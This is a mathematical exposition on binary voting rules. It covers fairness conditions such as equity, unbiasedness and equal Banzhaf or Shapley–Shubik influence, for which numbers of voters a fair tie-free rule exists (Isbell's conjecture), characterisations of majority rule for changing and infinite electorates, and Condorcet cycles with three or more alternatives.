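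Under majority rule, the bloc of 12,000 loses if the other voters oppose it by a margin of more than 12,000, whereas a winning coalition under the longest-run rule succeeds even if all the others unite against it. This weakens the comparison between the two rules. The size of the smallest winning coalition also does not show how often a minority wins. In the cross-committee rule with 100 professors, there are 100 ways to combine a department and a committee. If everybody votes by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of these combinations votes unanimously is at most 200/2¹⁹, or about one in 2,600, and in all other cases the majority decides. Under the nine-voter district rule, whose smallest winning coalition is a much larger share of the electorate, the minority wins in more than a tenth of all profiles. Colleagues who tend to agree would make unanimous combinations more common under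 the cross-committee rule than coin tossing does.

Gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one side, is a harder problem. Suppose four of nine voters support the second alternative and a mapmaker knows who they are. Of the 280 possible maps, 60 put two of the four in one district and two in another, so the four defeat the five. All 280 maps give every voter the same role, so equity provides no reason to reject these 60. If the mapmaker chose a map at random instead, the four would win with probability 60/280, or about 21%.

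Bartholdi and colleagues treat a rule's openness to manipulation as separate from its equity, and suggest looking for an independent condition that captures resistance to manipulation. The separation is reasonable for the abstract rule, which gives nobody an advantage until somebody assigns the roles. It is also reasonable for misreporting, since monotone rules are strategy-proof on strict ballots whether or not they are equitable. But for gerrymandering the two questions are not entirely separate. Bartholdi and colleagues show that every assignment of voters to roles produces the same voting rule if and only if the rule is anonymous, so any other equitable rule gives some power to whoever assigns the roles.

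## For which numbers of voters is there a fair rule that never ties?

Equity matters most when the number of voters is even, because an anonymous and neutral rule must then return a tie whenever the voters split equally, and so cannot be resolute. Equal splits are common in small groups. If everybody votes by tossing a coin, six voters split equally 31% of the time and 100 voters 8% of the time.

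With abstention, no neutral rule is resolute whatever the number of voters, so the question is interesting only for strict ballots.

### Ways to avoid a tie

A casting vote violates anonymity if the chair also votes as an ordinary member, as in the four-voter rule. It does not if the chair votes only to break ties among an even number of other members. When those members don't tie, one side leads by at least two votes, so the chair's vote could not have changed the result. The procedure is therefore equivalent to simple majority among an odd number of people, including the chair.

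Tossing a coin to break a tie treats all voters alike and gives each alternative the same chance. But the votes no longer determine the result, so the procedure is not a binary voting rule. Letting a randomly chosen voter break the tie has the same effect as a coin, because half the voters support each alternative.

Another way to avoid ties is to keep anonymity and limit neutrality, which Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly studied for two alternatives in 2011 and 2013. If neutrality is required except when the votes divide equally, only two anonymous, monotone and resolute rules remain. Both follow the majority in every unequal vote, and they differ in which alternative wins an equal division. Many committees use one of these rules when they treat a tied motion as lost. If every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, this rule keeps the status quo 54% of the time with 100 voters and 66% with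 six.

Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, weaken neutrality in a different way. Their condition, consequential neutrality, requires each alternative to win in the same number of profiles. Every neutral and resolute rule satisfies it, because reversing the votes matches each win for one alternative with a win for the other. With two voters, four of the 16 resolute rules are neutral and six are consequentially neutral. (The formula that Ozkes and Sanver print gives 12 instead of six, because it counts each rule twice.)

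For two alternatives, consequential neutrality is compatible with anonymity and resoluteness for any number of voters. Under the odd-or-even rule, for example, the first alternative wins in exactly half of all profiles. But Ozkes and Sanver show that with two voters, no rule with these three properties also satisfies weak Pareto. Weak Pareto requires each alternative to win when both voters support it. Anonymity requires the same alternative to win in both profiles where the voters disagree, so one alternative wins in three profiles and the other in only one.

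Their argument extends to 4, 8, 16 and all higher powers of 2. For these n, the number of profiles with p supporters is even for every p between 1 and n − 1. The first alternative also wins exactly one unanimous profile, which makes its total number of wins odd. But under a fair rule that never ties, it must win half of all profiles, which is an even number.

If the rule must also be monotone, so that added support never hurts an alternative, even the weaker condition of consequential neutrality fails for every even n. An anonymous, monotone and resolute rule is a quota rule. With a quota of n/2, the first alternative wins in more than half of the profiles, and with a quota of n/2 + 1 it wins in fewer than half.

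### Isbell's problem

The remaining option is to keep neutrality, monotonicity and resoluteness, and replace anonymity with a weaker kind of fairness. Self-dual games exist for every number of voters. John Isbell asked which numbers allow an equitable one, which he called a fair game.

An equitable, neutral, monotone and resolute rule for n voters exists if and only if some transitive group of permutations of the voters contains no fixed-point-free permutation whose order is a power of 2. A permutation is fixed-point-free if it moves every voter, and its order is the fewest times it must be applied to return every voter to their original place.

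To prove the "only if" half, take such a rule. Its symmetries form a transitive group. Suppose that one of them, g, is fixed-point-free and has an order that is a power of 2. Then g moves the voters in cycles whose lengths are powers of 2 greater than 1, and so even. Let the voters in each cycle alternate between the two alternatives. Applying g then reverses every vote. The result must stay the same because g is a symmetry, but it must also reverse by neutrality. This is possible only if the result is a tie, which a resolute rule never returns, so no such g exists.

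Harper (2026) also proves the converse in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*. Given a suitable group, let the majority win every unequal vote. For equal votes, put two coalitions of n/2 voters in the same class if a permutation in the group turns one into the other. A coalition is never in the same class as its complement, because a permutation that exchanged the two would have only cycles of even length. Repeating it a suitable odd number of times would then give a fixed-point-free permutation whose order is a power of 2, which a suitable group does not contain. The classes therefore come in pairs, and the rule can let either class in each pair win.

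### A fair rule for six voters

*Transitive Avoidance Games* (2016) contains a simple example. Arrange six voters in three columns, with a, b and c in the top row and a′, b′ and c′ below them. Any four voters win. Three voters win in two cases:

- They come from different columns, and an even number of them are in the top row. These coalitions are {a′, b′, c′}, {a, b, c′}, {a, b′, c} and {a′, b, c}.
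- Two of them fill a column, and the third is in the next column, where the first column counts as following the third. These coalitions are {a, a′, b}, {a, a′, b′}, {b, b′, c}, {b, b′, c′}, {c, c′, a} and {c, c′, a′}.

Exactly one of any two complementary groups of three wins. If the voters in one group come from three different columns, one group has an even number of voters in the top row and the other has an odd number. If one group fills the first column and has a member in the second, its complement fills the third column and has the other voter in the second. The next column after the third is the first, not the second.

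Moving every voter one column along is a symmetry of the rule. Swapping top and bottom in two columns at once is also a symmetry, because it changes the number of voters from the top row by 0 or 2. Together these symmetries can move any voter into any other's place, so the rule is equitable. Harper obtains the same rule, apart from the voters' names, from a group of 60 permutations that can move any two voters into the places of any other two. The rule is therefore also 2-equitable, and for each pair of voters, exactly two of the other four can complete a winning group of three.

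The same idea works for any odd number of columns, three or more. The permutations now shift everybody along by the same number of columns, possibly zero, and swap top and bottom in an even number of columns. Any permutation that moves the columns has an order divisible by an odd number greater than 1, so a permutation whose order is a power of 2 must leave every column in place. Since the number of columns is odd and the number of swaps is even, at least one column has no swap, and its two voters don't move. An equitable, neutral, monotone and resolute rule therefore exists for 6, 10, 14 and every larger number that is twice an odd number.

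### Isbell's conjecture

Multiples of 4 are more difficult. Some have suitable rules, but others, including every power of 2, have none. An electorate of 36 has one, because it can form six districts of six, use the six-voter rule within each district, and then apply the same rule to the six district results.

Isbell (1960), in *Homogeneous games. II*, conjectured that repeatedly doubling an electorate eventually makes such rules impossible. Any number of voters can be written as 2ᵃb, where b is odd. Under the conjecture, every odd b has a number m(b) such that no equitable, neutral, monotone and resolute rule exists when a is at least m(b). The smallest such m(b) is 1 for b = 1. For b = 3 it is 2, by a result of Bereczky that Harper reports, so there is a rule for six voters but none for 12, 24 or 48.

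Harper also reports Pablo Spiga's result that m(2ᵏ − 1) is at least k, so m(b) can be larger for larger b. A construction in which every pair of points is a voter shows why. There are 2ᵏ points, each labelled with a different string of k binary digits. This gives 2ᵏ⁻¹(2ᵏ − 1) voters, which is six for k = 2, 28 for k = 3 and 120 for k = 4.

Adding a fixed nonzero string to every label, digit by digit and without carrying, moves every point. But two points that differ by exactly that string swap places, so their pair is unchanged, and each such addition therefore leaves some voters fixed. Another permutation moves all the nonzero strings around a single cycle of length 2ᵏ − 1 and preserves sums. Together with the additions, it generates a group that can move any pair to any other. Since 2ᵏ − 1 is odd, the only permutations in this group whose order is a power of 2 are the additions, so suitable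 rules exist for 28 and 120 voters.

Isbell's conjecture was still open in late 2026, according to Harper. Halpenny proved it for groups that preserve no division of the voters into equal blocks, so the proof does not cover rules with districts. In 1981, Fein, Kantor and Schacher used the classification of finite simple groups to prove that every transitive group of permutations of two or more voters contains a permutation that moves every voter and whose order is a power of some prime. Their theorem does not settle the conjecture, because the prime need not be 2. In the six-voter rule, for example, moving everybody one column along has order 3.

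Peter Cameron, Péter Frankl and William Kantor extended the conjecture from 2 to all primes in 1989. Cameron, in *Fair games and fixed points*, notes that Eleonora Crestani and Spiga have disproved the strongest version. Their counterexamples concern odd primes, so they do not affect the voting problem. Ellis and Harper (2024), in *Derangements in intransitive groups*, proved a variant for groups that also act on a vector space. However, the fixed-point-free permutation in their theorem does not always have the kind of order that Isbell's conjecture requires.

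### Measuring a voter's influence

A group might ask only for equal influence instead of equal roles. The two standard measures of influence both count how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the first in 1954. Suppose the voters join a coalition one at a time in random order. The voter who turns the coalition into a winning one is called pivotal, and a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability of being pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the indices add up to 1.

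In the four-voter rule, voter a is pivotal when second or third in the order. If a comes first, a alone doesn't win, and if a comes last, the other three have already won. The index of a is therefore 1/2. The other three voters have equal roles and share the remaining half, so each has an index of 1/6.

The second measure is named after John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1964, although Lionel Penrose had introduced it in 1946. A voter's Banzhaf index is the probability that their vote decides the result when each of the others votes by tossing a coin. In the four-voter rule, a is decisive in the six of eight cases where b, c and d don't all agree, so a has an index of 3/4. Voter b is decisive in only two of eight cases, when a opposes both c and d, so b has an index of 1/4, as do c and d. The four indices add up to 3/2 rather than 1.

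Dhar and colleagues show that, for a neutral, monotone and resolute rule, a voter's Banzhaf index equals w/2ⁿ⁻² − 1, where w is the number of winning coalitions that contain the voter. In the four-voter rule, a belongs to seven winning coalitions and each other voter to five, which again gives 7/4 − 1 = 3/4 and 5/4 − 1 = 1/4. Equal Banzhaf indices therefore mean that every voter belongs to the same number of winning coalitions.

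Both indices can be derived from the probability that a voter is decisive when everybody votes for the first alternative with the same probability p, independently of the others. In the four-voter rule, a is decisive with probability 3p(1 − p), and each other voter with probability p(1 − p). Setting p = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf indices. Averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik indices. This is because voters who arrive at random times between 0 and 1 arrive in a random order, and when one arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p.

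A rule is unbiased if all voters have the same chance of being decisive for every p. Unbiased rules therefore give all voters equal indices of both kinds. Equivalently, a rule is unbiased if, for each coalition size, every voter belongs to the same number of winning coalitions of that size.

### Which electorates allow equal influence?

A counting argument rules out unbiased rules for some even n. The C(n, n/2) coalitions containing half of the voters form complementary pairs, and exactly one coalition in each pair wins. The C(n, n/2)/2 winning coalitions have n/2 members each, which gives n × C(n, n/2)/4 memberships in total. If the rule is unbiased, every voter belongs to the same number of these winning coalitions, C(n, n/2)/4. This must be a whole number, so C(n, n/2) must be divisible by 4.

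With four voters, C(4, 2) = 6, so three pairs win. These pairs have six memberships in total, which four voters cannot share equally. With six voters, C(6, 3) = 20, so ten groups of three win. They have 30 memberships, and the six-voter rule gives each voter five. In general, an equal share is C(n, n/2)/4 memberships per voter, so C(n, n/2) must be divisible by 4. Since 2 divides C(n, n/2) as many times as there are ones in the binary form of n, this holds unless n is a power of 2. Equitable rules are unbiased, so this also proves that no equitable and resolute rule exists for 4, 8 or 16 voters.

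For every other even n, Dhar and colleagues construct an unbiased rule. The majority wins every unequal vote. To settle equal votes, they set one voter, z, aside and place the others in a circle. Voter z needs n/2 − 1 allies to make up half of the electorate. Two groups of allies belong to the same class if rotating the circle turns one into the other. Each class has n − 1 members, and when C(n, n/2) is divisible by 4, the number of classes is even. Voter z wins with the groups in half of these classes and loses with the rest. The results for coalitions without z follow by neutrality.

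Voter z then belongs to C(n, n/2)/4 winning coalitions of size n/2. Rotating the circle is a symmetry, so the other voters share the remaining memberships equally, which gives each the same number as z. With six voters and neighbouring pairs as the winning allies, this produces the earlier rule again, with a in the place of z and the others seated in the order a′, b, c′, c, b′.

For 12 voters, such a rule exists, although no equitable rule does. It needs a list of 462 winning coalitions of six, which can be generated from 21 of the 42 classes. Dhar and colleagues suggest that their results may help bring fair resolute rules into practical use. A committee might still prefer a coin toss, which gives both sides an equal chance in each tied vote. A fixed list equalises influence only across all possible votes, and members who lose a 6–6 vote may reasonably ask why the other six are on the list.

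No weaker requirement based on the Shapley–Shubik index helps when n is a power of 2. Let wₖ be the number of winning coalitions of size k that contain a given voter. If all voters have an index of 1/n, a formula by Dhar and colleagues implies that

w₁/C(n−1, 0) + w₂/C(n−1, 1) + … + wₙ/C(n−1, n−1) = (n + 1)/2.

When n is a power of 2, all the denominators on the left are odd (for n = 4, they are 1, 3, 3 and 1), so the sum can be written as a fraction with an odd denominator. The right-hand side cannot be written this way, because n + 1 is odd. Equal Shapley–Shubik indices are therefore possible for every number of voters except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

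A rule that never ties can give all voters equal Banzhaf indices for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. A voter's Banzhaf index depends only on how many winning coalitions include that voter, so a voter who belongs to fewer winning coalitions of one size can make up the difference by belonging to more of another size. In 1995, Meyerowitz constructed such rules for every power of 2 from 16 up.

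With eight voters there is too little room for such offsets. Dhar and colleagues prove this by considering the size of the smallest winning coalition:

- If one voter can win alone, the rule is a dictatorship.
- Suppose the smallest winning coalition is {1, 2}. All 64 coalitions that contain both voters win. So do 64 of the 128 that contain exactly one of them, and equal indices require 32 with voter 1 and 32 with voter 2. Every voter must therefore belong to 96 winning coalitions. Any winning coalition that contains voter 3 also contains 1 or 2, and there are only 96 such coalitions, so they must all win. The same is true for voter 4. But then {1, 3} and {2, 4} both win, although they have no member in common.
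- If the smallest winning coalitions have three members, equal indices require either two or six of them, and further counting excludes both possibilities.
- If no three voters win, any five do. Only coalitions of four can then make the indices differ, so equal indices would make the rule unbiased. This is impossible because C(8, 4) = 70 is not divisible by 4.

The table shows whether a neutral, monotone and resolute rule with each kind of fairness exists.

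| Voters | Equitable | Unbiased | Equal Shapley–Shubik indices | Equal Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any odd number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 4, 8 | no | no | no | no |
| 16, 32, 64, … | no | no | no | yes |
| 6, 10, 14, … | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 12, 24, 48, … | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Other multiples of 4 | for some, such as 28 and 36 | yes | yes | yes |

### How the kinds of fairness are related

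Anonymity implies equity, equity implies unbiasedness, and unbiasedness implies equal Banzhaf indices and equal Shapley–Shubik indices. The nine-voter district rule is equitable but not anonymous. No rule for 16 voters is unbiased or has equal Shapley–Shubik indices, but Meyerowitz's rules for 16 voters have equal Banzhaf indices.

Any unbiased rule for 12 voters fails to be equitable, but odd electorates have such rules too. Dhar and colleagues give one for nine voters. The majority wins unless one of these nine coalitions of four votes together, in which case that coalition wins:

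- {1, 2, 3, 4}, {4, 5, 6, 9}, {3, 7, 8, 9}
- {1, 4, 5, 7}, {2, 5, 6, 8}, {3, 6, 7, 9}
- {1, 2, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 7, 8}, {1, 3, 4, 8}

Any two of these coalitions share a voter, as this kind of rule requires, and every voter belongs to four of them, which makes the rule unbiased. But no symmetry of the rule can move voter 1 into voter 2's place. Among the four coalitions that contain voter 1, only one pair shares no other member, while among the four that contain voter 2, three pairs share no other member.

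Bhatnagar proves that unbiased rules without equity exist for every sufficiently large odd number of voters. Winning coalitions under these rules must also have at least √n members, because the counting argument for equitable rules relies only on the fact that every voter belongs to the same number of smallest winning coalitions.

### Equal influence with weights

For weighted rules, all these kinds of fairness are the same as anonymity. If voter i weighs at least as much as voter j, then i can replace j in any winning coalition that contains j but not i, and the coalition still wins. Different coalitions remain different after this replacement, so i belongs to at least as many winning coalitions as j. If i and j belong to equally many, then j can also always replace i, so swapping them never changes a result.

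Even if the rule is not neutral, voters with equal Banzhaf indices have equally many swings and so belong to equally many winning coalitions. If all the indices are equal, any two voters can therefore swap places without changing a result, so the rule is anonymous. This strengthens the earlier result that an equitable weighted rule must be a quota rule, because equal Banzhaf indices are a weaker requirement than equity. The same comparison works for the Shapley–Shubik index, which also gives i at least as much influence as j, and more unless the two are interchangeable.

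An even number of voters therefore cannot all have equal influence under a neutral and resolute weighted rule. With up to five voters, every neutral, monotone and resolute rule is weighted, so two or four voters must have unequal influence under any such rule. This is why six is the smallest even number of voters with a fair resolute rule.

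## Does the characterisation hold when the electorate changes or is infinite?

Whether a fair rule can avoid ties depends on the number of voters. May's theorem, which allows ties, holds for every finite number of voters, but it applies to each number separately, so it does not relate a committee's decision to the one the committee would make if one member left.

If a rule f gives a result for every finite list of votes, conditions can link the decisions of different electorates, so that the results for small groups determine those for larger ones. When two voters disagree, anonymity and neutrality force a tie. Strong Pareto requires that an alternative with supporters and no opponents wins, which determines the results for (1, 1) and (1, 0). These three conditions therefore give majority rule for one or two voters without positive responsiveness, and a linking condition can extend it to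 larger groups.

### Merging and dividing groups

In *Majority rule for profiles of arbitrary length*, McMorris, Mulder and colleagues (2021) study rules that apply when separate populations combine, emphasising a condition called consistency. In its usual form, consistency requires two groups with the same result to keep it when they merge. If one group ties, the merged group must adopt the other group's result.

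If five people vote 3–2 for the first alternative, they can be divided into two opposing pairs and one remaining supporter. Each pair ties and the supporter alone elects the first alternative, so by consistency the first alternative wins when the groups merge. The same division works for any lead, with abstainers placed in a separate group that ties.

This argument assumes nothing about voters who change their minds, but anyone who thinks 51–50 should be a tie will reject consistency as well as positive responsiveness. The difference-of-votes rules violate consistency. If a win requires a lead of more than five votes, and two groups each vote 4–0 for the same alternative, each group's vote is a tie, but their combined vote is a win.

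In its full form, path independence would require the result to be the same however the whole group is divided into two parts, with one representative per part casting that part's decision as a vote. Majority rule fails this requirement when the votes are (1, 1, −1). If the first voter forms one part, the other two voters tie, so the representatives vote 1 and 0 and the first alternative wins. If the two supporters of the first alternative form one part, the representatives vote 1 and −1, which is a tie.

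Aşan and Sanver (2002), in *Another characterization of the majority rule*, use a weaker form, which they call weak path independence. They keep anonymity and neutrality, and replace positive responsiveness with weak path independence and Pareto optimality. Quesada (2009), in *Parallel axiomatizations of majority and unanimity*, weakens path independence in two parts:

- If an alternative wins, at least one division into two groups must produce that win.
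- If the result is a tie, every division must produce a tie.

Together these extend majority rule from pairs to every larger group. Suppose the rule follows the majority in every group of fewer than n voters, and consider a group of n.

1. If the two sides are equal, any lead for one alternative in one part is matched by a lead for the other alternative in the other part. The representatives therefore tie in every division. No division produces a win, so the result is a tie.
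2. If the first alternative leads, separate one of its supporters from the rest. The first alternative is still ahead or level among the rest, so the two representatives elect it, which rules out a tie. A win for the second alternative would need a division in which the second leads in one part and is ahead or level in the other. It would then lead overall, which it does not.

The strict unanimity rule, under which even one abstention prevents a win, also satisfies both parts. The two rules differ only because they treat pairs differently. Quesada characterises both using the same conditions on groups of one or two, except for one about misreporting. For majority rule, no pair can misreport together and bring the result closer to what every member with a preference wants. For unanimity, no individual can gain by misreporting, assuming that an indifferent voter wants a tie. Each rule fails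 the other's condition at (1, 0), where one voter prefers the first alternative and the other is indifferent. Majority rule elects the first alternative, and the indifferent voter could obtain a tie by voting against it. Unanimity gives a tie, which the pair could turn into a win by both voting for the first alternative.

### Leaving out one voter at a time

Gerhard Woeginger's condition of 2003, reducibility to subsocieties, compares a group of n voters with the n groups that remain when one person leaves. Let x₋ᵢ be the profile without voter i. For two or more voters, the condition is

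f(x) = f(f(x₋₁), f(x₋₂), …, f(x₋ₙ)).

Woeginger's motivation, which Krukowski (2023) quotes in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, comes from university councils whose chair sometimes abstains while monitoring a ballot. If the chair rotates, each of the n members is left out in turn. The council's decision should then match the one it would reach by treating the n results as votes.

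When the votes are (1, 1, −1), leaving out either supporter of the first alternative leaves one vote on each side, which is a tie. Leaving out the opponent leaves two supporters, so the first alternative wins. These three results form the profile (0, 0, 1), in which the first alternative has a supporter and no opponents, so it wins by strong Pareto. Pareto majority, which lets an alternative win only if nobody opposes it, violates the condition because it returns a tie at (1, 1, −1) but elects the first alternative at (0, 0, 1).

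The general proof again proceeds by induction on the number of voters. Suppose the rule follows the majority in groups of n − 1.

- **Equal support:** Leaving out a supporter of the first alternative puts the second ahead, and leaving out an opponent puts the first ahead. Leaving out an abstainer changes nothing. The list of results is therefore the original profile with every vote reversed, so f(x) = f(−x). By neutrality f(−x) = −f(x), so the result is a tie.
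- **A lead for the first alternative:** Leaving out one person can reduce its lead to zero but cannot put the second alternative ahead. At least one of the smaller groups still elects the first alternative, so by strong Pareto it wins.

Krukowski includes anonymity among his conditions, but this proof for two alternatives never uses it. McMorris and Powers (2012), in *The Majority Decision Function on Median Semilattices*, also prove a more general theorem without it. Reducibility and strong Pareto can therefore replace both anonymity and positive responsiveness. Reducibility makes voters equal through its effect on pairs. When two people disagree, leaving out each in turn lets the other decide, which swaps their votes, so the rule must give the same result before and after the swap.

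The remaining conditions are all necessary. Krukowski's examples include the rule that always ties, which violates only strong Pareto, and a rule that elects the first alternative whenever it has a supporter, which violates only neutrality.

A rule that requires more than two thirds of the votes cast conflicts with reducibility only at the boundary, where one vote can change the result. At 600–400, the result is a tie whoever leaves, so the rule satisfies the condition. At 600–300, the first alternative has exactly two thirds, so the rule gives a tie. If an opponent leaves, the first alternative wins, and if a supporter leaves, the result is still a tie. Removing each of the 900 voters in turn therefore gives 300 wins and no losses, so reducibility and strong Pareto require the first alternative to win at 600–300. A supporter of the rule can reply that every threshold has a boundary where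 one vote matters.

### How close is majority rule to dictatorship?

Quesada (2009), in *A short step between democracy and dictatorship*, characterises majority rule without assuming anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency or monotonicity. Six conditions leave only majority rule and hierarchies of dictators, in which everybody has a rank and the highest-ranking participant decides:

- **Unanimity:** If everybody casts the same vote, including abstention, that vote is the result.
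- **Reduction:** For any two voters who vote differently, one of them can stand in for both by casting the result of an election between the two.
- **Substitutability:** In any two-voter election, a third person can replace at least one of the voters without changing the results.
- **Exchangeability:** If the result of a two-voter election differs from both votes, it stays the same when the voters exchange votes.
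- **Parity:** In two-voter elections, each of the three results occurs in three of the nine profiles.
- **Resoluteness:** With three voters, at most nine of the 27 profiles give a tie. (This is weaker than never returning a tie.)

Quesada's formal version of substitutability is too strong because it requires the third person to be able to replace the same voter against every possible opponent. In a hierarchy, this is possible only between people with neighbouring ranks, so the first, third and fifth in rank violate it. The version above follows his verbal description, and his proof still holds with it.

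The proof depends on what happens when two people disagree. If the result is a tie for some pair who disagree, the conditions make every pair follow the majority. Reduction then replaces a supporter and an opponent with one abstainer, or a supporter and an abstainer with one supporter, without changing the sum of the votes. For example, (1, 1, −1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0), then (1, 0), then (1). Once all remaining votes are the same, unanimity gives the result, which agrees with the original majority.

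If disagreeing pairs never tie, one member of each pair is a dictator, and substitutability turns these relations into a ranking of all voters. The three-voter condition excludes some stranger rules, including one under which a disagreeing pair elects the first alternative, but a supporter of the first alternative paired with an abstainer elects the second. That rule satisfies parity but ties in ten three-voter profiles.

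Majority rule and dictatorship give equally many ties in two-voter elections. They differ from three voters upwards:

| Voters | Profiles | Majority: wins for each alternative | Majority: ties | Dictatorship: each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 31 | 19 | 27 |
| 5 | 243 | 96 | 51 | 81 |

A seventh condition separates majority rule from the hierarchies. For every size from three upwards, some group of that size must tie in fewer profiles than those in which it elects the first alternative. Adding this condition makes ties rarer and leaves majority rule. Adding its negation extends parity to larger groups and leaves the hierarchies, and so leads to dictatorship.

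This connection is surprising, but it is a weak argument for majority rule. People object to a dictator because one person decides, not because ties are as common as wins. The later version of the paper, *A short step between democracy and dictatorship* (2012), uses five conditions that the unanimity rule and two kinds of dictatorship also satisfy, then adds further conditions to distinguish the rules.

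Xu and Zhong (2010) change the setting more radically by fixing everybody's preferences and varying only who belongs to the group. Neutrality and positive responsiveness compare profiles in which people vote differently, so they cannot be applied here. As Quesada explains, Xu and Zhong's equal-treatment condition requires that when two people disagree, neither gets their way. Miroiu's 2004 characterisation still uses a form of responsiveness, while *Yet another characterization of the majority rule* (Alcantud, 2019) uses none of May's three conditions.

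### Infinitely many voters

All these results concern finite electorates. With infinitely many voters, May's conditions contradict each other. Fey (2002), in *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population*, numbers the voters 1, 2, 3, … and uses strict ballots. Such an electorate could represent future generations, for example if a reform should go ahead only when it benefits most of them.

Suppose the first alternative has infinitely many supporters a₁, a₂, a₃, … and infinitely many opponents b₁, b₂, b₃, …. The permutation that exchanges aₖ with bₖ for every k reverses the whole profile. The result must stay the same by anonymity and reverse by neutrality, so it is a tie. If one opponent becomes a supporter, both groups are still infinite, so the same argument gives a tie. But positive responsiveness requires the first alternative to win, so no rule satisfies all three conditions.

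The tie occurs even if only every millionth voter supports the first alternative. If monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness, some rules remain, but under them an alternative wins only if fewer than some fixed number of voters oppose it or, under one of these rules, if only finitely many do.

One response is to restrict the permutations in the definition of anonymity. In finite electorates, this allowed district rules. In infinite electorates, May's conditions are consistent again if anonymity covers only permutations that move finitely many voters, but they then allow far worse rules than district rules.

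Fey's examples use free ultrafilters, which are self-dual games in which the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins and no finite coalition wins. Like any self-dual game, a free ultrafilter gives a neutral and positively responsive rule on strict ballots. Moving finitely many voters never changes its result. But if we divide the voters into a million groups by taking every millionth voter, starting from each of the first million, exactly one group wins against everybody else. If every group lost, their complements would all win, and so would the overlap of those complements. But that overlap is empty, so it cannot win. Proofs that free ultrafilters exist rely on the axiom of choice, so nobody can write one down explicitly.

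Fey therefore uses an intermediate condition from Luc Lauwers, bounded anonymity. A permutation is bounded if the share of the first n voters whom it moves beyond position n tends to zero as n grows. Exchanging 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on is bounded, because it moves at most one of the first n voters past n. The result must therefore be a tie when the odd voters back one alternative and the even voters back the other. Exchanging the multiples of three with all the other voters, in order, is not bounded.

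Bounded permutations preserve a coalition's asymptotic density, which is the limit of its share of the first n voters. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of three have density 1/3. Conversely, if two infinite coalitions with infinite complements have the same density, some bounded permutation turns one into the other. So bounded anonymity makes the result depend only on density, at least where a density exists and both the coalition and its complement are infinite. Neutrality then forces a tie at density 1/2.

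A single voter has density zero, so no single change of vote can break a tie at density 1/2. Fey replaces positive responsiveness with a version that requires monotonicity and requires a tie to break if the new supporters have positive density. Majority rule by density follows. Suppose every voter whose number is not a multiple of three supports the first alternative, which gives it density 2/3. Some of these supporters form a coalition of density 1/2, which would tie on its own. The rest have density 1/6, so adding them must produce a win. The same argument works for any density above 1/2.

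Some coalitions have no density. Suppose the supporters are voter 2, voters 5 to 8, voters 17 to 32, and so on, with each block four times as long as the previous one. Their share of the first n voters keeps moving between about one third and two thirds as n grows, so Fey's conditions do not determine the result. Fey notes that almost all coalitions have a density, but almost all of these are ties, because if everybody votes by tossing a coin, the density is 1/2 with probability 1.

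In *May's theorem in an infinite setting*, Surekha and Bhaskara Rao (2010) avoid the undetermined cases by considering only coalitions that have a density. On these, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, anonymity, positive responsiveness and the irrelevance of null coalitions (those of density zero). Anonymity and responsiveness cannot keep their original meanings here, because the sets of odd- and even-numbered voters have densities and would produce the same contradiction as before.

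Both versions of majority rule depend on the order of the voters. Suppose the multiples of three vote for one alternative and everyone else votes for the other. If we renumber the voters by listing two multiples of three for every other voter (3, 6, 1, 9, 12, 2, …), the multiples of three have density 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the majority changes sides although nobody has changed their vote. Time provides a natural order for future generations, but in an infinite population without such an order, the choice of numbering can decide the election.

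## What happens with three or more alternatives?

With three or more alternatives, majority votes on every pair can leave a group without a winner. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C as follows:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B 2–1, B beats C 2–1, and C beats A 2–1. Whatever the group chooses, two of its three members agree on another alternative they would rather have. Three rankings that rotate in this way form a Condorcet cycle.

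Anonymity and neutrality require a three-way tie here. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, voter 1's ranking becomes voter 2's, voter 2's becomes voter 3's, and voter 3's becomes voter 1's. Neutrality requires the choice to change with the names, and anonymity requires it to stay the same, so it must include all three alternatives.

Horan and colleagues cite a result by Hervé Moulin on when such ties are unavoidable. With three alternatives, they are unavoidable when the number of voters is a multiple of three. With two voters, a rule can avoid ties, but only by sometimes choosing an alternative that both voters rank last. If one voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C and the other B, A, C, swapping A and B exchanges their rankings, so the only single winner an anonymous and neutral rule can choose is C.

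### Many rules satisfy May's conditions

A rule now chooses one or more alternatives from whatever set is available, and if it chooses several, they are tied. Horan and colleagues extend positive responsiveness to this setting. Suppose the rule chooses A, alone or in a tie, and one voter then raises A relative to B. The rule must still choose A, must not choose B, and must not choose anything it did not choose before.

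Many rules satisfy this condition along with anonymity and neutrality. If voters submit strict rankings, these include all strict scoring rules, which give each alternative points for its position in each ranking, with more points for a higher position. The Borda count is one example. These rules have a drawback, which Horan and colleagues illustrate with seven voters from an example by Peter Fishburn:

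| Number of voters | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | B | A | A | C |
| Middle | A | C | B | B |
| Worst | C | B | C | A |

A and B have three first places each, but A has three second places and B only two. A therefore scores more than B under every strict scoring rule, and C comes last or at least behind A. But if C withdraws, B beats A 4–3, so the presence of a losing alternative changes the winner.

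To exclude this, Horan and colleagues add a condition called Nash independence, adapted from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It requires that a rule's choice stay the same when alternatives it did not choose are removed.

B also beats C 4–3, so it is a strict Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative in a majority vote. Horan and colleagues prove that when rankings are strict and such a winner exists, choosing it is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Nash independence. The theorem covers any number of voters and alternatives. If the number of voters is even, positive responsiveness must apply to changes by several voters at once, as in their corrected version of May's theorem.

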